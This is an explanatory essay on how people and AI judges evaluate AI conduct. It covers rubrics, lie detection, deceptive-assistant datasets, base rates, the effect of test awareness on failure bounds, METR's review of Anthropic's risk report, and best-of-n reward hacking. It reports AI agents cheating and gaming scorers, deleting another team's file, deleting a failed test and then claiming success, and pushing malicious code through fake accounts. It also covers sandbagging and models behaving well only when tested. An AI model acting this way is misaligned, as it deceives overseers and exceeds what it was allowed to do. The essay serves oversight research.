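Length seriously complicates the comparisons. Always picking the longer output would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after replacing the lower-quality output with a new version longer than the excellent one. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

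Suppose that being longer helps an output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, both in percentage points, then

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives 13.3 for L and 7.0 for Q, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 94%. This estimate doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and the new versions may have differed in more than length.

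When length was balanced, lawyers picked the excellent output 57% of the time by the same calculation. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, though the two figures cover different sets of pairs. The follow-up collected only comparisons, so we don't know how much length had helped the rubric scores.

Many rubric items didn't distinguish between outputs from different levels. About three-quarters of the item-by-item comparisons were ties. The items were mostly relevant. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of 84 items matched one of the six dimensions in the prompt, usually completeness. But a capable model probably covers most of the main points even when asked for intermediate work.

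The rubric's weights caused problems when GPT-5.4, acting as an LLM judge, scored the same outputs that the lawyers scored. It gave better outputs more points for their merits but then deducted points for their faults, and on average its rubric ranking was slightly reversed (−0.250). Ignoring the deductions improved its ranking considerably but changed the lawyers' ranking little.

The right answers are also somewhat uncertain. Outputs were labelled "excellent" simply because the prompt had asked for excellence. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought this kind of variation was realistic, but when GPT-5.4 compared outputs to check the levels, it preferred "excellent" outputs to "good" ones only 69% of the time. Some of the lawyers' judgments that were counted as mistakes may therefore have been correct.

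The results by experience make this more puzzling. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice picked the higher level 74% of the time, while those with 20 years or more, of whom there were only seven, did so 56% of the time. If comparisons work by drawing on tacit knowledge, the most experienced lawyers should have done best. Perhaps they cared less about length, had better standards than the prompt's, or were less careful.

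### When the better-looking answer is worse

In the legal study, length nearly always favoured the intended answer. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a test where appearances are often misleading. The researchers took 1,147 pairs of AI responses from existing datasets, choosing those with complicated instructions, flawed reasoning or a worse response that was much longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no items for each instruction without seeing the responses. Two people worked separately on each list, and a senior reviewer merged their versions.

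LLM judges picked the better response under three conditions:

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric it wrote itself | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

A judge can score below 50% here by going on appearances. All seven models scored slightly higher when they wrote their own rubric, and at least 22 percentage points higher still when they used one written by people. Newer models may write better rubrics.

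The model-written rubrics failed mostly by leaving things out. Five methods of generating them recovered only 26% to 54% of the human-written items, and more than half of the items they produced matched no human item. In one case, a user asked for code to convert database queries from one system to another "to handle all the cases", which is impossible. The human rubric required the response to admit this. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and design patterns instead, so the honest response failed and one that falsely claimed to cover everything passed.

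The judges did worst on safety questions. With self-written rubrics, they were right only about 25% to 39% of the time, because those rubrics tended to reward doing what the user asked even when the right response was to refuse. With human rubrics, accuracy was around 90%. A rubric generated from the task alone may therefore leave out the very items an overseer needs to check values.

Two human annotators also judged 100 of the pairs. They were 92% accurate with the human-written rubrics and 61% accurate with rubrics written by Gemini. This shows that a bad rubric can lower competent people's accuracy towards chance. It doesn't show that a good rubric beats an overall impression, because nobody judged the pairs without a rubric.

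LLM judges sometimes misapplied good rubrics too. One request was for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback, and the rubric treated both the format and the real player as essential. The judge noted that neither response featured a real NFL quarterback, but still chose the one that passed four of the five items. In another case, both responses passed every item, so the judge made up an extra criterion to choose between them. A rubric therefore also needs rules for ties and for responses that fail an essential item.

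The two benchmarks reached opposite conclusions partly because of how their makers chose the cases. Overall comparisons are easy when better work also looks better. A good rubric is most useful when better work doesn't look better, but a reviewer usually can't tell beforehand whether that is the case.

### Asking one question at a time

Kahneman's trick with the exam essays also seems to work on LLM judges. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), Huynh, Shelby and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B mark school essays and judge how well AI outputs followed instructions. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the models' rankings matched people's.

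On instruction-following, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.167 when it received all the items together and 0.464 when it received each one separately. Llama improved by almost as much. When the models received all the items together, they tended strongly to answer "yes". Huynh and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which an early opinion influences later answers. For essays, the gains were smaller, and on a few items GPT-4o did better when it received them all together.

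Examples also helped, at least for essays. When the researchers added background and three sample essays to GPT-4o's separate questions, its agreement with people about word choice rose from 0.452 to 0.554.

However, splitting a judgment into items didn't reliably bring the models closer to people. On instruction-following, GPT-4o's single overall scores had a τ of 0.536 with people's overall scores, compared with 0.464 for separate items. These figures compare different kinds of score, and both models are old. But the result fits the problem with weights, since counting the share of items passed gives trivial and vital instructions equal weight. Huynh and colleagues also measured only agreement with people, not accuracy.

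### Interviews, essays and clinical examinations

Job interviews probably provide the best evidence for rubrics from outside AI, because interviewers don't control the measure of job performance, although that measure is often a supervisor's ratings. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an impression. In a structured one, every applicant gets the same questions, and the interviewer scores each answer on a fixed scale. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) estimated that structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with job performance and unstructured ones at 0.19.

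Structured interviews change the questions as well as the scoring, so the rubric alone can't explain their advantage over unstructured ones. Adding more structure also doesn't always help much. In 1994, Allen Huffcutt and Winfred Arthur sorted interviews into four levels of structure and found that validity rose from 0.20 at the lowest level to 0.56 at the third, but only to 0.57 at the highest.

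People can also form impressions from answers that contain no information. Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson (2013) had students interview other students and predict their grades. Some interviewees secretly picked their answers by a random rule. None of the interviewers reported noticing, and predictions were less accurate with an interview than with the student's earlier grades alone.

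Essay grades are hard to verify because there is no outcome to check them against. In 1961, Paul Diederich and two colleagues had 53 readers from several professions sort 300 student essays into nine grades, with no instructions about what to value. They found that 94% of the essays received at least seven of the nine grades. The readers fell into groups that seemed to care most about different qualities, such as ideas, grammar or organisation. Diederich later built a scoring scale from these differences, and a company could sensibly use disagreement among its reviewers in the same way.

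Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in 2007 and found that rubrics can make markers more consistent, especially when the markers have examples and training. They also concluded that using a rubric doesn't in itself make the judgments valid.

The strongest evidence against checklists comes from medicine. In clinical skills examinations, medical students and doctors see actors playing patients while an examiner either ticks off actions on a checklist, such as asking about sleep, or rates the whole performance. Brian Hodges and colleagues (1999) examined 14 students, 14 trainee doctors and 14 experienced family physicians. The experienced physicians got the highest overall ratings but the lowest checklist scores, perhaps because they reached the diagnosis with fewer questions and the checklist gave points for asking them.

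A checklist can therefore suit beginners but not experts. An AI agent may soon outgrow a rubric in the same way, for example if it loses points for skipping a step for good reason. But the examiners in these studies knew medicine and could see why a physician left out a question. Someone who can't follow an agent's work can't tell an expert shortcut from carelessness.

Checklists have no clear advantage in reliability when examiners rate simulated clinical work. In a 2015 review of 45 studies, Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues found that examiners agreed with one another about equally well using checklists and overall rating scales, at around 0.8 for both. But the overall ratings usually covered several broad qualities on scales with written descriptions, so they were closer to a short rubric than to an unguided impression like a reviewer's "no".

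### Counting one defined failure

A rubric can be as short as one item. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan made public in December 2026, reports how often agents from 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

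Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

Once there is a definition, people can use counts, unlike impressions, to compare two models on the same tasks and see whether a new version has improved. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, for instance, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. People can also attach a margin of error to a count, which for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker can therefore easily separate 4% from 63%, but small differences in rank mean little. The user who told Redwood Research that Claude models seemed misaligned may have been right, but nobody can calculate a margin of error for that impression.

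Two agents with the same average can still behave very differently. An agent that cheats every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, the same as an agent that cheats in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. The first has a specific fault that might be fixable, while the second is unpredictable. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can check for this difference.

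A count of failures is also reliable only if the method for detecting them is. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), both people and LLM judges can be unreliable at noticing when an agent games a task. Efroni plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can automatically record when an agent takes one. The resulting count is reliable for the planted shortcuts but does not cover the others that agents will find in ordinary use.

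Other studies suggest that cheating isn't limited to Gray Swan's scenarios. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the tests were converted.

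It is less certain how well these figures measure an agent's values in general. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that small-scale cheating is a warning sign for more serious settings. An agent willing to cheat over a file store would plausibly cheat over something bigger. But a perfect record on all 25 scenarios is much weaker evidence that an agent will behave well elsewhere, because the same agent could still talk a man out of his doubts about writing to his brother.

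### Choosing a method and combining them

Rubrics work well for requirements that somebody can state in advance and check against the record, such as whether an agent asked before deleting a file. They are most useful when the overseer needs a pass mark, when outsiders have to repeat the scoring, or when polish might mislead the judge. People who know the subject should write the items, preferably before seeing any outputs, and test whether each item separates good cases from bad. The list isn't always required to be long, since a single good cue has beaten overall impressions in lie detection. Rubrics help less when their items leave a lot to interpretation, as with the psychiatrists who barely agreed despite training with a shared rubric.

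Comparisons suit differences of degree that judges notice but can't list. They work best with several judges and with pairs alike in length and style. To find out what bothers the reviewer about the brother conversation, the company could write a second version, equally long and warm, in which the assistant reminds the man of his doubts, and ask the reviewer which is better.

The time saved on each comparison can also disappear in a large batch. In a 2019 analysis of comparative judgment in education, San Verhavert and colleagues estimated that each piece of work needs about 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70. Since each comparison covers two pieces, a batch of 200 would need roughly 1,200 comparisons. At the lawyers' speed, this would take about 38 hours, while scoring every piece once with a rubric would take about 16. But one rubric score per piece may not be reliable enough.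 When several lawyers scored the same output in the legal study, their agreement was only 0.442. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.70 would take three scorers per piece, or about 47 hours in total.

A company can use both a rubric and an overall impression on the same cases, but the order matters. As an officer in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman redesigned its interviews for recruits. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit. He had them first score six traits one at a time, using factual questions, and then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier, and give an overall score. By his own account, the sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old impressions, and the final intuitive score did as well as the sum. Scoring the traits first gave interviewers something to base their overall judgment on and kept that judgment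 from influencing the six scores.

This seems to conflict with the jam study, where students who first analysed their reasons made worse judgments. But Kahneman's interviewers answered set questions about facts, while the students had to invent explanations for their tastes. The reviewer's situation has some of both. If her items cover what the assistant did, scoring them first is probably safe. If she has to explain why something felt wrong, the company should get her verdict before she explains it.

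The company can find out which order works better by splitting the work between two reviewers. One scores every conversation in a batch on one rubric item before moving to the next item, and the other gives only overall verdicts. Neither sees the other's answers. Someone then reads the conversations on which they disagree, including those that passed every item but that the second reviewer disliked without being able to say why. Such unease is easy to dismiss, as OpenAI did in 2025 when some testers felt that a new version of GPT-4o was slightly off. If the reader finds a fault that the rubric missed, the company can write an item for it and test that item on conversations that neither reviewer has seen.

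## How well people detect deception and hidden aims from behaviour

A reviewer can mark a fault only if it shows in what she reads. Suppose the assistant steered the man towards writing to his brother because users who start a long task are more likely to come back. It would do best to make the letter seem like his own idea, and the better it did this, the more the conversation would look like an ordinary one. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the reviewer's problem for decades by asking people to tell lies from truths.

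### Lies between people

In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying, with no special training or equipment. On average, they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People whose jobs involve catching liars did no better. The judges identified 47% of lies as lies but also mistook 39% of truths for lies, so their accusations were weak evidence that someone was lying.

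Liars behave much like truth-tellers. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 88 behaviours in which the median difference between the two groups was d = 0.10. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. At 0.10, the groups overlap by 96%. People also trust the wrong signs. Many wrongly believe, for example, that liars look away. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a $900 million programme in the United States taught airport staff to watch passengers for 92 cues, but training of this kind has had limited success.

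In most of these experiments, judges cannot check the statements they are given, but people outside the laboratory usually can. When Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie, most mentioned evidence such as another person's account or a later confession, and hardly any had relied on the liar's manner alone. Someone checking an AI agent often has evidence of this kind, because a log shows which files the agent opened, whatever the agent says. But the brother conversation consists only of words, so the reviewer is in much the same position as Bond and DePaulo's judges.

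### One good cue

In nine studies, Verschuere and colleagues tested whether people detect lies better when they judge statements on a single cue, usually how detailed each statement is. Honest people tend to give more detail about places, times and events, and more details that could be checked. In most of the studies, other people judged the same statements using any cue they liked or several cues at once. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) repeated two of the studies with 549 new participants in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*.

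| Statements | One cue | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten alibis (Studies 2 and 3) | 65–70% | 50–52%, any cue |
| Live interviews (Study 6) | 79% | None |
| Transcripts, no decision rule (Study 8) | 59% | 54%, four cues |
| Transcripts, with a decision rule (Study 9) | 66% | 59%, four cues |
| Repeat of Study 8 by Zickfeld and Elbæk | 62% | 64%, four cues |
| Repeat of Study 9 by Zickfeld and Elbæk | 67% | 64%, four cues |

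The accuracy figures for the alibis come from averaging many judges' ratings of each of 64 statements, then applying a cutoff chosen from the other study's data. A single judge would probably do worse. The 79% figure comes from four interviewers who talked to 44 people and judged them truthful if they scored at least six out of ten for detail. The interviewers correctly classified 91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars. Nobody interviewed the same people without the rule, so we can't tell how much of this success was due to the rule.

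How well people detect lies from a cue depends on which cue they use. People who rated the detail in video statements separated liars from truth-tellers very well (d = 1.73), while those who rated how much the speakers looked away barely did (d = 0.21). Telling judges that the purpose was to detect lies made almost no difference, so their stereotypes about liars didn't affect the ratings.

Zickfeld and Elbæk's results weaken the case for ignoring other cues. They count their repeat of Study 9 as a success and their repeat of Study 8 as a failure. Even the successful repeat is weak evidence that the two methods differ, because the data were only 1.23 times as likely if they did as if they didn't. The comparison group's four cues also included detail, so both groups had the best cue available. But Zickfeld and Elbæk had no unguided group, so their comment doesn't challenge the largest gap in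 the original studies, which was between judges who had a good cue and judges who had to find their own.

The success of a single cue fits the research comparing formulas with experts, since people only have to notice how detailed a statement is, and a fixed rule then classifies it as truthful or deceptive.

### When a language model supplies the detail

Detail is a useful cue only as long as liars leave it out. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) gave GPT-4-turbo 262 invented stories about personal experiences and asked it to make them sound truthful without making them much longer. In one version, they told it to add only details that nobody could check. For instance, it added a moonlit lake and some faded brochures in a drawer to a story about a trip to Italy. People then judged the rewritten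 stories alongside 243 true ones. They could no longer tell the two apart, even when they went by detail (d of −0.07 and −0.04).

The rewriting worked only against the kind of judge it was aimed at. When the model aimed its changes at a computer classifier, people who rated detail could still tell true stories from false ones to some extent (d of 0.30 and 0.36). When it aimed its changes at people, classifiers were still right 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 51% when it aimed them at classifiers. An overseer could therefore use both kinds of judge, though a liar who knew this could try to fool both.

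Only the liars in this experiment had help from a language model. If honest people used one too, their accounts would also gain detail. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) suggests that such detail would be weak evidence of honesty. Statements rewritten by a model scored higher on Reality Monitoring, a checklist of the details people typically give about real memories, whether the aim was to sound truthful or deceptive. An AI agent that writes this way by default will seem honest to anyone who judges honesty by detail.

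Checkable details are much harder to fake. If an agent reports that it asked another team before deleting their file, the reviewer can look for the question in the message log, but there is no similar record of what the man would have decided on his own.

### Spotting a deceptive assistant

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people can recognise deception by an AI system. They showed transcripts to paid online workers with experience of checking AI outputs and asked whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered the same question. The transcripts came from three datasets:

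- In Hidden Agenda, an assistant posing as a helpful tutor tries to get the user to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link.
- In Web of Lies, an assistant argues for wrong answers to factual questions.
- In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary task, such as booking travel, while secretly working on a harmful one.

| Dataset | Majority of people | GPT-5-mini | Always answering "suspicious" |
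|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 83% | 82% | 64% |
| Web of Lies | 73% | 82% | 67% |
| SHADE-Arena | 42% | 58% | 67% |

Tossing a coin would score 50% on each dataset, but always answering "suspicious" would score higher because about two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive. The test used only 60 to 64 transcripts per dataset, so the difference between 83% and 82% is a single transcript.

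The Hidden Agenda result is encouraging because outside readers usually caught manipulation that had worked on the original user. A transcript counted as deceptive only if that user had done what the assistant wanted. However, the readers had the advantage of knowing that something might be wrong. They may also have recognised the harmless transcripts by their style, since GPT-4o-mini wrote most of each one.

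On SHADE-Arena, people did worse than random guessing, and the model did worse than it would have by flagging every transcript as harmful. People noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at noticing sabotage hidden among routine operations. But some answers marked wrong may have been right, because Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as harmless if the agent finished its main task but not its secret one. The harmless group could therefore include agents that tried to do harm and failed.

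The researchers also removed the agents' written reasoning, because it made deception too easy for both people and the model to spot. An overseer who can read an agent's reasoning therefore has a considerable advantage, at least when that reasoning is an honest account of what the agent is doing.

### Help that doesn't help

Xu and colleagues tested whether splitting a hard judgment into easier ones improves people's accuracy, using cases where GPT-5-mini had been least confident. The model broke each case into an average of about nine smaller questions, answered them, passed those it was unsure about to people, and combined the results. This raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions that need a web search and by 25 points on questions about long texts, but lowered it on graduate-level science.

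The method got none of 17 deception cases right, while most unaided people were right on nine of them and the model alone was right on 14. The model had split the topic of the conversation into smaller questions, rather than splitting the question the researchers wanted answered. When an assistant gave gardening advice, for example, the smaller questions were about gardening, not about whether the assistant was being deceptive. A score of zero on a yes-or-no question suggests that the combined answers mostly failed to address it.

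An overseer could instead let the model judge the easy cases and send the doubtful ones to people, which requires a way to tell which cases are doubtful. Across all the tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether its answers were right, but on the deception datasets its confidence was no better a guide than chance.

People don't always make good use of a reliable detector either. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people read ten short statements about events such as operations and car accidents. Each statement came with a verdict presented as coming from an AI lie detector, and participants then gave their own. The researchers made up these verdicts, using the true answers to make them right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

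People with the accurate detector reached an AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. The detector alone reached 0.90, so people would have done much better by copying its output. With the poor detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector alone scored 0.54, which is not a clear difference.

People mostly resisted the detector's accusations. When the accurate detector judged a statement deceptive, people moved its rating about 17 points towards "truthful" on average, on a 100-point scale, but they moved ratings of statements it judged truthful only about three points towards "deceptive". They also moved further from accusations made with more confidence. The scale explains some of this, because a verdict at the very end can move only one way, but not all of it, because people's changes to "truthful" verdicts didn't get larger with confidence. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty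 by default and find it socially difficult to call someone a liar. People who rated their own judgment highly also departed further from the detector.

Participants had only the text, so these weren't broken-leg cases, in which a person knows a plain fact that a formula lacks. Nobody in this experiment judged an AI agent. The effect could be smaller when reviewers do, because they may be more willing to accuse a program than a person.

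A judge can also lack the evidence needed to check a claim. In preliminary tests reported in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), language models acting as judges were generally good at spotting slanted advice on factual questions when they had the source documents, but not when they saw only the advice. A person without the documents would lack the same evidence.

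Levy and colleagues also describe a failed attempt to deceive people. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It endorsed the code from a second fake account, emailed the project's maintainer to press for approval, and falsely reassured a user. The people involved were alert enough to stop it, and they could inspect the code itself instead of relying on the messages about it.

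### What a flag is worth

Even a very good judge will mostly raise false alarms if bad conduct is rare. Suppose that the reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and that 1% of 10,000 conversations are bad. She flags 80 of the 100 bad conversations and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 80 of her 575 flags are right, or about 14%. If b is the share of conversations that are bad, the general formula is

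share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The table applies this to her and to the judges of human lies. It treats each lie as a bad case and assumes that accuracy stays the same when lies become rare, which may not be true.

| Judge (sensitivity, specificity) | 10% bad | 1% bad | 0.1% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge in Bond and DePaulo (0.47, 0.61) | 12% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
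| Interviewers rating detail (0.67, 0.91) | 45% | 7% | 0.7% |
| The reviewer, by assumption (0.80, 0.95) | 64% | 14% | 1.6% |

When 1% of cases are bad, an accusation from the average judge raises the chance of a lie from 1% to 1.2%.

The reviewer originally marked eleven of 200 conversations. With these error rates and 1% of conversations bad, we would expect her to flag between eleven and twelve, of which only one or two would be bad. If the assistant had done nothing wrong, she would still flag about ten. Her eleven verdicts could all be correct if her specificity is close to 1, but we can't determine that from the number of flags.

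Even if she caught every bad conversation, only 17% of her flags would be right, up from 14%. Raising her specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 would make 45% of them right. A second reader with the same error rates could also check the conversations she flagged. If the two readers' mistakes were independent, 72% of the conversations both flagged would be bad, but the pair would miss 36 of the 100 bad conversations instead of 20. The second check would help less if the readers tended to make the same mistakes.

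*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for a much rarer event, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The scan was looking for internet access rather than misconduct, so the 9.2 million flags weren't false accusations, but they show how much harmless material a wide search can bring in. An earlier search missed one of the four incidents because the transcript was in a set that Anthropic hadn't realised had internet access, so a better judge wouldn't have helped.

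### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose that each conversation has the same chance p of containing a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 conversations with no failures and a judge who never misses one. If her sensitivity is 0.80, she catches only 80% of failures, so the company needs 30,000/0.8, or 37,500, conversations. At 0.47, which is people's sensitivity to lies, it would need about 64,000.

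False alarms add to the work. With a specificity of 0.95, she would flag about 1,875 of 37,500 good conversations, and somebody would have to correctly clear each one before the company could claim a clean record. Reading all 37,500 once, at five minutes each, would take 3,125 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, before any rechecking.

The calculation is also valid only if the samples are independent and the judge's misses are random. Thousands of conversations on similar topics provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, no number of conversations can establish an upper limit on how often it happens. Rare failures can also cluster in unusual places. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner. A random sample of 30,000 from the 481 million transcripts would have had about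 a one in 4,000 chance of including any of them.

An agent that behaves differently when tested is a more basic problem for the bound. The formula limits the failure rate only in situations like those in the sample. If the agent can recognise tests, the company has sampled only its behaviour under test, and the measured failure rate may not apply elsewhere.

Suppose that the agent recognises a share q of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but in the remaining tests it fails as often as it does in ordinary use. The judge sees failures at a rate of (1 − q)p, so even with perfect judgment the limit becomes

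p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − q))

If the agent recognises 90% of the tests, 30,000 clean results exclude only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 99%, they exclude only rates above 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the results exclude no failure rate, however many tests the company runs.

After the incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could have come from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. Counting failures can't settle which, because either would reduce the number.

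Drawing the sample from real use avoids part of the problem. If the agent can't tell which conversations someone will read later, it can't save its good behaviour for those. The company then has a valid bound on the failure rate for that period and those users. But any failure it finds has already affected someone, and the agent may still be waiting for a situation that hasn't come up.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

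Companies have to make decisions about their models without the evidence these calculations require. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also argues that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their alignment.

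Anthropic rates what each of these four sources of evidence shows as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and reaches "very unlikely" only by combining them. Combining them is reasonable if they could fail independently. But a model that recognised tests could undermine both the alignment tests and what Anthropic thinks it learned from earlier models. One limitation Anthropic lists for its case is that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

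On 20 October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of this case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

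The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged an argument about the models without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

Other METR reviews have drawn on more evidence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. This is evidence from real use, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures or what a model might do inside the company. METR had access to extensive private data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk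 had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The October conclusion is mostly about what the models could do, while alignment verification is about what they would do. Evidence that a model can't cause harm is a good reason not to expect harm, but it doesn't show whether the model would cause harm if it could. Evidence about capabilities can also mislead. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a team looking for models that hid their abilities at first classified only one of five purpose-built models correctly. Even if METR was right about the July models, a more capable successor with the same values could pose a higher risk.

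## What happens when the agent is trained to satisfy its judge

So far the judge's error rates have been fixed, and the agent's behavior hasn't depended on them. Once developers train the agent on the judge's verdicts, it does. If the reviewer passes one bad conversation in five, and training makes the assistant more likely to repeat whatever she passed, the faults that remain will be the ones she can't see.

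### How selection finds a judge's mistakes

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's errors matter more when a developer uses its scores to select outputs. In a fixed sample, noise averages out, and a bias that affects few outputs hardly matters. If the developer instead generates many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, that output is probably good, but the judge probably overrated it. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, half of the winner's expected lead over the average output is error. With 100 outputs, the winner scores about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above average but is really only about 1.8 standard deviations better.

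Rare outputs that fool the judge badly are more dangerous. Suppose the quality of an assistant's ordinary replies has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge scores them all correctly. One reply in 1,000 is manipulative, with a real quality of −2, but the judge scores it 5.

| Replies to choose from | Chance that the winner is manipulative | Judge's average score for the winner | Winner's average real quality |
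|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −0.1 |

In a random sample, 99.9% of this judge's scores would be exactly right. But when the judge chooses from 1,000 replies, the reply it scores highest is on average slightly worse than one picked at random, even though the top score is higher than it was with fewer replies to choose from.

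*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same rise and fall with real reward models. The fall was more pronounced when the reward model was trained on noisy labels or less data. In some runs, real quality fell from the start, and in a few it recovered after a long flat stretch.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for where the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one, if scores follow bell curves and vary more for wrong answers:

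n ≈ exp(gap² / (2 × extra spread²))

The gap is how much higher right answers score on average, and the extra spread is how much larger the standard deviation of scores is for wrong answers. With a gap of 1, n is about 3,000 if the extra spread is 0.25 and about 7 if it is 0.5. So the safe amount of selection depends heavily on how erratically the judge scores wrong answers, which an overseer without an answer key can't measure.

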